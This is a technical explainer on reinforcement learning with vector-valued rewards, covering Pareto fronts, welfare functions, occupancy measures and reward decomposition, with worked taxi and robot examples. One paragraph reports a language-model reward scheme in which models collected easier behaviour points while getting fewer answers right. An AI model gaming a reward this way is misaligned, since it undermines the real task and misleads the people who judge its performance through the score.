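# Reinforcement learning with decomposable rewards: Markov decision processes with vector-valued feedback and welfare objectives

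## What a decision process is and what changes when the reward is a vector

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a series of decisions in which each choice affects both what the decision maker gets now and which situation comes next. It is the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called the reward. In the textbook version, the reward at each step is a single number. A vector reward has several numbers, called components, which measure different things, such as the cost and duration of a trip, or how well a delivery service treats each of its customers. Somebody then has to decide how to weigh the components against each other. A welfare function is a formula that does this by turning the vector into one number, which is used to rank ways of acting.

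### The process with a single reward

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The program that makes its decisions is the *agent*. At each step the agent is in some *state*, which for this robot is just a battery level, high or low. It picks an *action*: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (on a low battery only) go and recharge. The next state depends partly on chance, so the model needs *transition probabilities*, which give the probability of each next state for every state and action. Searching on a high battery leaves the battery high with some probability α and low with probability 1 − α. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. The *reward* is 1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery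 runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

The agent's aim is a high total over the whole run, even at the price of a poor next step. That total is the *return*. Most formulations shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.5 and the five rewards −1, 2, 6, 3, 2, the return is −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2. It is quicker to work backward, using the fact that each return is the next reward plus γ times the return after it. Just before the last reward, the return is 2. One step earlier it is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, then 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, then 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, and at the start −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2. Discounting also keeps the return of an endless run finite, since a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ). A process that stops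 after a fixed number of steps doesn't need discounting, so γ can be 1.

Because chance enters, one policy produces different returns on different runs. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state, roughly the average over a great many runs. A policy is optimal if no other has a higher value from any state, and with a single reward and a finite process there is always at least one such policy. The Bellman optimality equation characterises its values, which textbooks write V\*:

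$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr]$$

In words, the value of a state, if the agent acts optimally, is the expected reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. In an exercise from the same chapter, the agent repeatedly chooses between going left and going right. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0 on the way back to the start, while going right gives 0 immediately and 2 on the way back. With γ = 0.9, the discounted reward for a round trip is 1 to the left and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the right, so the equation for the start is V = max(1 + 0.81V, 1.8 + 0.81V). The solution is V = 1.8/0.19, about 9.47, and going right is better even though going left gives its reward sooner. The two actions tie at γ = 0.5, and left is better at γ = 0.

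The Bellman equation relies on two properties of ordinary numbers. The first is that returns add up over time, so they can be split into the next reward and everything after it. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) stress this dependence in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. The second, which is rarely stated, is that any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so the "max" always has an answer.

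### What a vector changes

States and actions in reinforcement learning are often lists of numbers, but rewards, according to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, "are always single numbers". For the can-collecting robot, this hides a judgement that one rescue cancels out exactly three cans. A vector reward would be (1, 0) for a can and (0, −1) for a rescue, which leaves open how many cans offset a rescue.

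The rest of the model stays the same. Vectors add component by component, so each run has a *return vector*, and each policy has a *value vector*, the expected return vector from a given start. But the value vectors no longer always rank the policies. Suppose the left-hand loop above pays its 1 to one customer and the right-hand loop pays its 2 to another. Always going left has the value vector (5.26, 0) and always going right has (0, 9.47). Neither vector is larger than the other, so the "max" in Bellman's equation is undefined. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that single numbers order all policies completely but vectors order them only partially, and that completing the order takes extra information about priorities.

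### What the components stand for

A component of the reward is often an objective. Hayes and colleagues give the examples of a traveller choosing between car and subway, who cares about time, cost, comfort and reliability, and of reservoir operators who must supply irrigation water without flooding the shore. They also show that separate components let an agent explain its choices in terms that people can dispute. In their example, a robot has smashed a vase, and its owner asks why it did not swerve. An agent with one number can report only that swerving had a value 3.451 lower, while one with separate components can report that swerving would have nearly eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the probability of running into the family dog by 0.5%.

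In other work, the reward is a single number and the components are parts of it. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) splits the reward so that each part depends on only a few features of the state, trains a separate learner on each part, and chooses actions using the sum of the learners' estimates. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) shows that if the reward is a weighted sum of parts, the value is the same weighted sum of the parts' values.

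Developers of language models now routinely build rewards in this way. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) scores models that call external tools on the format of an answer (0 or 1), its correctness (−3 to 3) and the length of the reasoning (0 to 1, with the maximum at 512 words). *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reward with five terms, one for correctness and four for behaviour, such as avoiding redundant steps. The behaviour points were often easier to earn than the point for a right answer, so a model could collect them while getting fewer answers right.

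A component can also stand for a person or group whom the agent's actions affect. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) opens with the example of a logistics company whose new agent maximises completed deliveries. Deliveries go up, but within days customers in some places complain that their service has got worse. A week later nothing has improved, so the engineers raise the reward for deliveries to the neglected places, and the agent starts neglecting others. A count of deliveries doesn't record who received them, and the easiest way to raise it is to serve clusters of closely packed addresses. Fan and colleagues instead give each customer a component, so that the reward vector tracks service to each one separately.

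Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, call such people or groups *beneficiaries*. They chose the word to distinguish these recipients from the agent, which takes all the actions in the model.

The algebra is the same whether the components of the reward stand for one person's different goals or for different people, but the justification for a trade-off differs. A traveller who pays ten euros to save an hour bears the cost and enjoys the gain, and can say whether it was worth it. When the components are customers, one gains and another loses, and neither one's preferences are enough to decide whether the trade-off is justified.

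### Pareto optimality

Some comparisons need no exchange rate. If one policy gives two customers (4, 4) and another gives them (3, 4), the first is better on any sensible view. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no available alternative is at least as good in every component and better in one. So (3, 4) is Pareto optimal in a process that offers no such alternative.

This requirement is weak, yet some popular measures of fairness violate it. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, compare two decisions that impose costs of (1, 2) and (3, 3) on two people. Both people prefer the first. The Gini index, a common measure of inequality, is 1/6 for the first and 0 for the second, so an engineer who minimises it will choose the second.

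Where the "max" in Bellman's equation fails, we can use Pareto optimality instead and keep every vector that no other vector dominates. D. J. White proposed this in *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982). His method attaches a set of vectors to each state. For each action, it adds the immediate reward to every probability-weighted combination of vectors from the possible next states, and then it discards the dominated results.

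The scheme is natural and widely cited, but it does not work in general. *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension of the Bellman Equations* (Mifrani, 2023) gives a process with two states, two actions and three decisions, small enough to check all 64 policies. Six value vectors are Pareto optimal, but White's equations produce thirteen, including (30.0, −7.8), which no policy achieves. The equations fail because they combine continuations freely. They may pair one plan with the next state X and another with the next state Y, and if both paths later reach the same state, the two plans may call for different actions there. A policy that depends only on the current state and the time cannot act differently according to the path taken. With a single reward the problem does not arise, because the best continuation from a state is the same however the agent got there. White's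 equations do hold if every action has only one possible outcome, if there are at most two decisions, or if policies may depend on past states.

A correct list of Pareto optimal vectors can be too long to be useful in practice. Mandow, Perez-de-la-Cruz and Pozas (2021) show in *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision* that the number of solutions is exponential or infinite in most interesting cases, and they round the vectors to keep that number manageable.

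### Welfare functions

To choose a single policy, someone has to supply the missing ranking. A welfare function W takes a vector with one entry per component and returns one number; higher is better. The three simplest are

- the sum, $v_1 + \dots + v_n$, or *utilitarian* welfare (some authors divide by n, which leaves the ranking unchanged);
- the minimum, $\min_i v_i$, or *egalitarian* welfare;
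- the geometric mean, $(v_1 \times \dots \times v_n)^{1/n}$, or *Nash* welfare, for entries that are zero or more.

Fan and colleagues point out that the sum ranks (10, 0) above (4, 4). With (6, 3) as a further option, each function has a different favourite:

| Outcome for two customers | Sum | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | **10** | 0 | 0 |
| (6, 3) | 9 | 3 | **4.24** |
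| (4, 4) | 8 | **4** | 4 |

None of the three outcomes Pareto-dominates another, so the choice between them depends entirely on W. Cousins and colleagues trace the sum to the utilitarianism of Bentham and Mill, and the minimum to John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. They warn that the sum ignores who gets what, while the minimum can tie the whole system to one beneficiary who cannot be satisfied. The minimum also fails to distinguish (4, 4) from (4, 9), so Fan and colleagues compare the next-smallest entries when the smallest are equal. The geometric mean, which goes back to John Nash's work on bargaining, is a compromise between the sum and the minimum. It rewards a high total but drops to zero if anyone gets nothing.

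Hall and colleagues compare the same three ideas in a problem that grid operators face. Households with solar panels can generate more power than the local grid can carry, so the operator must cut some of them back. Minimising the total cut corresponds to the sum, and minimising the largest cut corresponds to the minimum. Maximising the sum of the logarithms of what each household may still feed in gives the same ranking as the geometric mean, and it never shuts a household off completely. The first rule can be defended because it allows more renewable energy, the second because it treats households equally, and the third because it protects those who invested.

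When the reward has only one component, the sum, the minimum and the geometric mean all equal that component. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes this for the sum and the minimum, and gives it as the reason ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning does not raise the normative questions that dominate problems with several parties.

A welfare function restores the ranking but often loses additivity, the other property that Bellman's equation needs. Suppose one step gives a reward of (1, 0) and the next gives (0, 1). The total is (1, 1), whose minimum is 1, but the minimum of each step is 0, so the minimums add up to 0. A weighted sum avoids this problem because weighting the rewards before adding them gives the same result as weighting their total. With the minimum or the geometric mean, the best next action may depend on who has already received what. Fan and colleagues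 illustrate this with a shopping assistant for a household that disagrees about dessert, where what it should buy today depends on whose favourite it bought last week.

### Origins

*Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) traces research on vector rewards back to a 1980 paper by Furukawa and to White's work of 1982, in which the task was to find the Pareto optimal policies. Roijers and colleagues surveyed the scattered literature and objected to taking the Pareto optimal set as the goal by default. They argued that the designer should first ask what is known about the user's preferences and which policies are acceptable, then use the answers to decide what counts as a solution. Most of this work treated the reward components as objectives. Later work treated them as beneficiaries and adopted the vocabulary of welfare economics.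 Siddique and colleagues trained neural networks on a welfare function in 2020, and papers by Fan and colleagues and by Cousins and colleagues followed. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also takes its welfare functions from the theory of distributive justice, and Hall and colleagues apply the approach to control engineering.

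## Writing down the process and the set of outcomes its policies can reach

A decision process with a vector reward has six parts, $(\mathcal S, \mathcal A, P, \mathbf R, \gamma, \mu)$:

- $\mathcal S$, a finite set of states;
- $\mathcal A$, a finite set of actions;
- $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- $\mathbf R(s,a)$, the reward for taking action a in state s, a vector with d entries;
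- γ, the discount factor;
- μ(s), the probability that a run starts in state s.

If the process stops after a fixed number of steps, the specification also needs that number, T.

When rewards are random, entering their averages in **R** is enough for computing value vectors, but not for applying a welfare function to the total of each run, because two rewards with the same average can vary by different amounts. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, study welfare of that kind and therefore assume that the reward for a given state and action is always the same.

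Their paper also contains an example small enough to write out in full. A taxi serves two districts, A and B, and has three steps left before it must recharge. The states are the two districts and the actions are *ride* and *move*. A ride leaves the taxi in the same district and pays (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. Moving takes it to the other district and pays (0, 0). Nothing is random, γ is 1, T is 3, and μ puts probability 1 on A. There are eight possible sequences of actions:

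| Actions | Total reward |
|---|---|
| ride, ride, ride | **(3, 0)** |
| ride, ride, move | (2, 0) |
| ride, move, ride | **(1, 1)** |
| ride, move, move | (1, 0) |
| move, ride, ride | **(0, 2)** |
| move, ride, move | (0, 1) |
| move, move, ride | (1, 0) |
| move, move, move | (0, 0) |

The totals in bold are undominated. Each of the others is worse than one of these three in some component and better in none.

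In symbols, the return vector and the value vector are

$$\mathbf G=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbf R(s_t,a_t),\qquad \mathbf V^\pi=\mathbb E[\mathbf G\mid \pi,\mu]$$

*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) uses separate symbols for the return vector and the value vector, because the return vector is random and the value vector is not. Suppose the taxi's software draws a random number at the start, then takes the actions ride, ride, ride with probability 0.4 and move, ride, ride otherwise. The return vector is (3, 0) on some runs and (0, 2) on the rest. The value vector is 0.4 × (3, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 2) = (1.2, 1.2), which no single run can produce.

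### Evaluating a policy, and trying to improve it

For a fixed policy π that depends only on the state, the value vectors of an endless process satisfy a vector form of Bellman's equation:

$$\mathbf V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Bigl[\mathbf R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathbf V^\pi(s')\Bigr]$$

The right-hand side only adds vectors and multiplies them by scalars, so each component satisfies its own scalar equation. A programmer can therefore evaluate a policy for twelve customers by running existing single-reward code twelve times, with the same transition probabilities and a different customer's rewards each time.

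Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states, two actions and γ = 0.5. Whatever the agent does, the next state is equally likely to be either one. The rewards are:

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | (1, 5) | (5, 1) |
| s₁ | (10, 1) | (5, 2) |

The policy that chooses each action with probability one half has an average reward of (3, 3) in s₀ and (7.5, 1.5) in s₁. For the first component, solving V₀ = 3 + 0.25(V₀ + V₁) and V₁ = 7.5 + 0.25(V₀ + V₁) gives V₀ = 8.25 and V₁ = 12.75. The same steps give 5.25 and 3.75 for the second component, so the value vectors are (8.25, 5.25) from s₀ and (12.75, 3.75) from s₁.

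Improving the policy is harder. With a single reward, an agent can switch to a better action in one state, which raises the value there without lowering it in any other state. Repeating this leads to an optimal policy. In Lu and colleagues' example, using action 1 more often in s₀ raises the second component and lowers the first, and in s₁ it does the opposite. Changing the policy in only one state cannot improve both components, but changing it in both states can. If the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.6 in s₀ and always in s₁, the value vector from s₀ rises to (8.9, 5.6).

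From s₁, however, the same change gives (16.3, 3.2), which lowers the second component from 3.75. No stationary policy improves on the half-and-half policy from both starts at once, even though better policies exist for each start separately. So a test for Pareto optimality has to compare policies from a fixed start, or from a fixed distribution μ over starts. Roijers and colleagues warn that the list of policies worth keeping can depend on μ, which doesn't happen with a single reward. But Lu and colleagues prove that if the agent keeps returning to every state whatever its policy, a policy that is Pareto optimal from one start is Pareto optimal from all of them.

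### Occupancy measures

Value vectors depend on a policy's probabilities in a complicated way, because an early choice changes how often every later choice comes up. It is easier to describe a policy by what it ends up doing. The *occupancy measure* x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s:

$$x(s,a)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbf 1\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Bigr]$$

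These numbers cannot be negative, and they must balance. The agent can only act in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere, so for every state s′

$$\sum_a x(s',a)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a).$$

These are the *flow constraints*. The value vector is then a weighted sum of the rewards, with the occupancy measure as the weights:

$$\mathbf V^\pi=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,\mathbf R(s,a)$$

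It is linear in x: averaging two occupancy measures averages their value vectors.

A process with a fixed number of steps needs a separate set of entries for each step. In Mifrani and Noll's version, x_t(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a. At step 1 the entries for each state add up to μ(s), and at each later step they add up to the probability of arriving there from the step before. The taxi that randomises between (3, 0) and (0, 2) has these entries:

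| Step | Ride in A | Move from A | Ride in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The two ride columns add up to 1.2 each, which is the value vector (1.2, 1.2) again.

We can also go from the table back to a policy, by dividing each entry by the total for its state and step:

$$\pi_t(a\mid s)=\frac{x_t(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x_t(s,a')}$$

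For the taxi, this means riding with probability 0.4 at step 1 and with probability 1 afterwards. The taxi doesn't need to remember the random draw, because its location at step 2 reveals the result. If the formula gives 0/0, the agent never reaches that state at that step, and any action will do. Mifrani and Noll prove by induction over the steps that every table satisfying the flow constraints comes from some policy. Their proof assumes that the process can start in any state, which is not true of the taxi, but the rule for 0/0 also covers processes where some starting states are impossible.

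So we can search over tables of numbers instead of policies. The taxi has two choices for each of six combinations of step and district, which gives 64 deterministic policies that use both, but the table has only twelve entries. As the number of steps increases, the table grows linearly and the number of policies grows exponentially. A later section uses this approach to maximise the welfare of expected returns.

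### The shape of the attainable set

The attainable set is the set of value vectors of all policies from a given start. In a finite process, it is a *convex polytope*, a bounded region with flat sides and no dents, such as a convex polygon in two dimensions.

First, the occupancy measures form a polytope. Finitely many linear equations and inequalities define the set, and it is bounded because each measure's entries sum to T or, in an infinite-horizon process, to 1/(1 − γ).

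Second, the value vector is a linear function of the occupancy measure, and a linear function turns a polytope into another polytope.

Third, every corner is the value vector of a deterministic policy. For any corner **v**, there are weights **w**, some possibly negative, such that **w** · **v** is strictly greater than **w** · **u** for every other attainable point **u**. Using **w** · **R** as a single reward gives an ordinary decision process, which has a deterministic optimal policy. That policy's value vector must be **v**, because **v** is the only attainable point with the highest score.

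Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, state the result for discounted processes in which every state is a possible start. Lu and colleagues, who had already proved convexity for stationary policies that randomise, say researchers had believed for more than a decade that such policies produce irregular shapes. In their two-state example, the attainable set from s₀ is a parallelogram. Its corners, the value vectors of the four deterministic policies, are (12.5, 2), (10, 2.5), (4, 8.5) and (6.5, 8).

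The attainable set for the taxi is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2). The sloping side lies on the line v₁/3 + v₂/2 = 1. At (1, 1) the left-hand side is only 5/6, so (1, 1) lies inside the triangle.

To average the value vectors of two policies, we can draw one of the policies at random once, at the start, or average their occupancy measures. Averaging their action probabilities can give a different result. For example, suppose we describe the (0, 2) plan as "always move out of A, always ride in B" and blend it with "always ride" so that the taxi rides in A with probability 0.4 at every step. The blend's value vector is (0.624, 1.44), which lies below the sloping side because the taxi sometimes collects one ride in A and then wastes a step on moving.

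Li and colleagues show, however, that when two policies differ in only one state, blending their action probabilities traces a straight line between their value vectors. They also show that neighbouring corners of the polytope nearly always come from two such policies. The taxi is an example if each step in each district counts as a separate state. A taxi that rides at every opportunity gets (3, 0), and changing only its first action to a move gives (0, 2).

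### What weighted sums can and cannot select

Suppose an operator gives weight w to rides in A and 1 − w to rides in B, and chooses the highest-scoring of the taxi's three undominated plans. The scores are 3w for (3, 0), 2(1 − w) for (0, 2) and 1 for (1, 1). The plan (1, 1) scores at least as high as (3, 0) only if w is at most 1/3, and at least as high as (0, 2) only if w is at least 1/2. No weight meets both conditions, so an operator who wants (1, 1) cannot get it by adjusting the weights. The gap is smallest at w = 0.4, where (1, 1) scores 1 and the other two plans tie at 1.2.

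No weighted sum selects (1, 1) as its only best point, because a weighted sum is highest at a corner of the attainable set or, if there is a tie, along a whole side, and (1, 1) is inside the set. Some mixture must also dominate (1, 1) because it is inside. Choosing (3, 0) with probability p and (0, 2) otherwise gives (3p, 2 − 2p) on average, and both entries are at least 1 when p is between 1/3 and 1/2. At p = 0.4 the average is (1.2, 1.2). Each run of the mixture leaves one district with nothing, so (1, 1) can still be the right choice for someone who cares about how every run turns out.

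The two lists are called the *Pareto front* and the *convex hull*. The Pareto front contains every value vector that no other available vector dominates. The convex hull, in this field's narrower use of the term, contains the available vectors that have the highest weighted sum for some set of non-negative weights. If the taxi may not randomise, the front is {(3, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2)} and the hull is {(3, 0), (0, 2)}. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company with three possible sites. Two are each rich in a different mineral, and the third has less of both. The owner may prefer the third site because it satisfies clients with different needs, even though no pair of prices would make it the most valuable.

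Mifrani and Noll show that if the agent may randomise, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum whose weights are all positive. In the taxi example, every point on the side from (3, 0) to (0, 2) maximises the sum with weights 0.4 and 0.6.

In practice, weights can't reliably select a particular point inside a flat side, because all the points on that side tie. In Lu and colleagues' example, starting from s₀, any weight above 1/2 on the first component selects (12.5, 2), any weight between 1/6 and 1/2 selects (6.5, 8), and any weight below 1/6 selects (4, 8.5). The points in between are also Pareto optimal, but the algorithm can return them only when the weight is exactly 1/2 or 1/6, and even then it may return any other point on the same side. A rounding error sends it back to a corner. Lu and colleagues add a bonus to the reward for randomising, which rounds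 off the flat sides so that a small change in the weights gives a small change in the policy. A larger bonus makes training more stable but moves the solution further from that of the original problem.

With two reward components, joining neighbouring undominated corners with straight lines gives the rest of the front, but with three or more, the corners alone don't determine which edges and faces belong to it. Li and colleagues found a case with only four states and three actions in which an undominated corner touches no undominated face, and a single edge connects it to the rest of the front.

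### Which policies to allow

The front depends on what a policy may use when it chooses an action, so a specification has to say what that is. A *stationary* policy uses only the current state. Other policies may also use the step number or the whole history, and any of these may be deterministic or stochastic (that is, randomised). For the taxi the choice matters:

| Policies allowed | Undominated value vectors |
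|---|---|
| Deterministic, district only | (3, 0) and (0, 2) |
| Deterministic, district and step | (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) |
| Stochastic, district only | a curve from (3, 0) to (0, 2), slightly below the straight line |
| Stochastic, district and step | the straight line from (3, 0) to (0, 2) |
| Stochastic, full history | the same straight line |

A deterministic stationary policy cannot produce (1, 1), because the taxi has to ride in A at step 1 and leave A at step 2. Peng and colleagues use this plan to illustrate why stationary policies may be inadequate. Lu and colleagues' theorem concerns processes that never end, so the third row doesn't contradict it. When time is limited, the state has to include the step number.

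In an endless process, too, deterministic stationary policies can be a poor choice. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White with one state and three actions, whose rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). None of the three policies that always repeat one action dominates another. But with γ = 0.9, repeating the third action has value (10, 10), while alternating between the first two has value of about (15.8, 14.2). Alternating is better than repeating the third action in both components whenever γ is above 0.5. A stationary policy that picks one of the first two actions with equal probability at each step does about as well as alternating, with an expected value of (15, 15).

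If policies can randomise, letting them depend on the past does not enlarge the set of attainable value vectors. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so even a policy that uses the full history has an occupancy measure that satisfies the flow constraints. The division formula converts that measure into a memoryless policy with the same value vector. This argument applies only to expected totals. If the welfare function is applied to each run separately, the agent may need to keep track of the rewards it has collected so far.

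Memory can help deterministic policies even when the outcomes are expected totals. In the counterexample to White's equations, Mifrani also searched all 16,384 deterministic policies that may remember past states. They gave exactly the thirteen undominated vectors that the equations give, compared with six for deterministic policies without memory. Chance events in the environment take the place of randomisation, because the policy can remember which state came up earlier and act on it later. A policy that can randomise doesn't need memory for this. For example, choosing between two memoryless policies with values (30.3, −9.0) and (28.7, −2.0), with probabilities of about 0.81 and 0.19, gives roughly (30.0, −7.7). This is slightly better than the (30.0, −7.8) that a deterministic policy can reach only with memory.

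If only expected totals matter, there is little mathematical reason to forbid randomising, but there are practical or ethical reasons. Roijers and colleagues mention medical treatment, where it may be wrong to choose a patient's therapy at random. They conclude that the full Pareto front is necessary only when policies must be deterministic and the welfare function may not be a weighted sum. In every other case the undominated corners are enough, because mixtures of them produce the rest. This conclusion assumes that welfare depends on expected totals.

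### Computing the undominated vectors

White's equations, which attach a set of vectors to each state, work backward from the last step. If U_t(s) is the set for state s at step t, and ND(·) removes the dominated vectors, then

$$U_t(s)=\mathrm{ND}\Bigl(\bigcup_a\Bigl\{\mathbf R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathbf u_{s'} \;:\; \mathbf u_{s'}\in U_{t+1}(s')\Bigr\}\Bigr).$$

The equations hold for the taxi, because each of its actions has only one possible outcome. The calculation takes three rounds:

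| Steps left | Starting in A | Starting in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 2), (1, 0) |
| 3 | (3, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) | not needed |

In the bottom row, a ride adds (1, 0) to the two vectors for A from the row above, which gives (3, 0) and (1, 1). A move adds nothing to the two vectors for B, so they stay (0, 2) and (1, 0). Since (1, 1) dominates (1, 0), the latter drops out.

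The sets can grow quickly. If an action can lead to any of k states, and each state has N vectors in its set, the action produces N^k combinations before any pruning. With ten vectors in each set and three possible next states, one action at one step produces a thousand combinations.

Pruning dominated vectors doesn't always shrink the set. Consider a process with one state, two actions that pay (1, 0) and (0, 1), and γ = 0.5. Over three steps, the discounted rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the agent chooses which component receives each. All eight plans produce different vectors, and the two entries always add up to 1.75, so none dominates another. Twenty steps give more than a million undominated vectors. If the process never ends, there are infinitely many, and they fill the line segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2).

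One remedy is to accept a small error. Roijers and colleagues describe approximate fronts, which may omit a vector if they contain another that is at most ε lower in every component. With ε = 0.1, about ten vectors can replace the million.

If mixtures are acceptable, or if the welfare function is a weighted sum, an algorithm can discard far more vectors. At each stage it can drop every vector it would not select under any weights. In the one-state process, this leaves only two vectors, regardless of the number of steps. This method also works when outcomes are random, because for any given weights it reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation.

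Li and colleagues search from corner to corner instead of using the backward recursion. Their algorithm solves one single-reward problem to find a first undominated corner, then checks the policies that differ from that corner's policy in one state, and repeats the check from each new undominated corner it finds. A process with 8 states and 7 actions has almost six million deterministic stationary policies, but the algorithm checks only 48 at each corner. Mifrani and Noll's method for processes with a fixed number of steps similarly moves between corners of the set of occupancy measures. Both methods compare each plan with mixtures as well as with other deterministic plans, so for the taxi they would return (3, 0) and (0, 2) and leave out (1, 1). An operator who wants to see the balanced plan among the options and cannot or will not randomise needs the longer list from White's equations.

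## Splitting a reward into components

The taxi's reward came already divided by district. Often a designer has only a single reward and splits it, either because the parts are easier to learn or because they help to explain what the agent does. The standard method is an *additive decomposition*, which writes the reward as a weighted sum of components:

$$R(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,R_i(s,a)$$

The components must combine linearly, but each R_i can be any function of the state and action. For example, a component can be a penalty on the square of a robot's speed or a bonus for having both feet on the ground.

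The *action value* Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π afterwards. If Q_i^π is the same quantity computed from R_i alone, the action values add up just as the rewards do:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}\sum_i w_iR_i(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb E_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}R_i(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]=\sum_i w_i\,Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

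The middle step swaps the order of the sums and takes the expectation of each component separately. This works even when the components depend on each other. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* gives the proof and notes that a designer can change the weights and re-evaluate the same policy without new learning.

The proof requires all components to share a discount factor and a policy. The shared-policy condition is easy to break by accident.

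### Learning each component separately

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build an agent from several learners, each with its own reward function. The learners report their action values to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. The obvious way to train them is to run Q-learning, the standard algorithm for a single reward, once for each component. After a step from s to s′ that pays r_i, it moves the estimate Q_i(s, a) towards the target

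$$r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a').$$

The "max" assumes that the next action will be the best one for component i, but the arbitrator chooses that action and may pick a different one.

Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of (0.75, 0.75) and stop, or go on to a fork where left gives (1, 0), right gives (0, 1), and the run then ends. With no discounting and both weights equal to 1, the safe option is worth 1.5 and the fork is worth 1. But the learners for the two components each value the fork at 1, the first because of the reward for going left and the second because of the reward for going right. The arbitrator adds these values to get 2, so it rejects the safe 1.5 and ends up with 1.

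Both learners are right about their own component. The mistake is to add values that come from two different policies, because the agent cannot turn left and right at once. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to an inequality, which holds for any non-negative weights:

$$\sum_i w_i\max_a Q_i(s,a)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,a)$$

The two sides are equal only if some action is best for every component with a positive weight. Otherwise the agent overestimates the value of states where the components favour different actions.

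The error can keep an agent from ever collecting a reward. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, the agent can collect the first component's reward r₁, collect the second component's reward r₂, or wait. Collecting either reward ends the run. Each learner computes the value of waiting as if the agent will collect that learner's reward on the next step, so the summed value of waiting is γ(r₁ + r₂). If both rewards are 1 and γ = 0.9, waiting has a value of 1.8 and collecting has a value of 1. The comparison is the same at every step, so the agent keeps waiting. Occasional random actions don't solve the problem, because the agent strictly prefers waiting.

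Laroche and colleagues call such states *attractors*. An agent that can move in four directions may get stuck between three pieces of fruit, because each step towards one takes it further from the other two. They prove that there are no attractors if the agent can undo every move, rewards are never negative and γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four directions, this limit is 1/3, and an agent with such a low γ gives almost no weight to distant rewards. There are also no attractors if no action is ever worse for any component than wasting a turn, as in some scheduling problems. But even without attractors, the agent's policy may not be optimal.

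### Learning from the shared policy

The remedy is for every learner to use the action that the arbitrator will take. The target becomes

$$r_i+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a^*),\qquad a^*=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_j w_j\,Q_j(s',a').$$

The weighted sum of the targets is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the ordinary target for the whole reward. Laroche and colleagues use this to prove that the sum of the learners' values satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, provided that each learner has access to the full state. Russell and Zimdars had reached the optimal policy in a similar way with Sarsa, an algorithm that learns from the actions an agent actually takes. If the arbitrator turns left at the fork, the two learners' values are 1 and 0. Their sum is 1, so the agent correctly takes the safe 1.5. Left and right are tied at the fork, so all the learners must break the tie in the same way.

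Another option is to treat every later action as equally likely. The values then add up correctly because all the learners evaluate the same random policy, but the agent is not meant to follow that policy.

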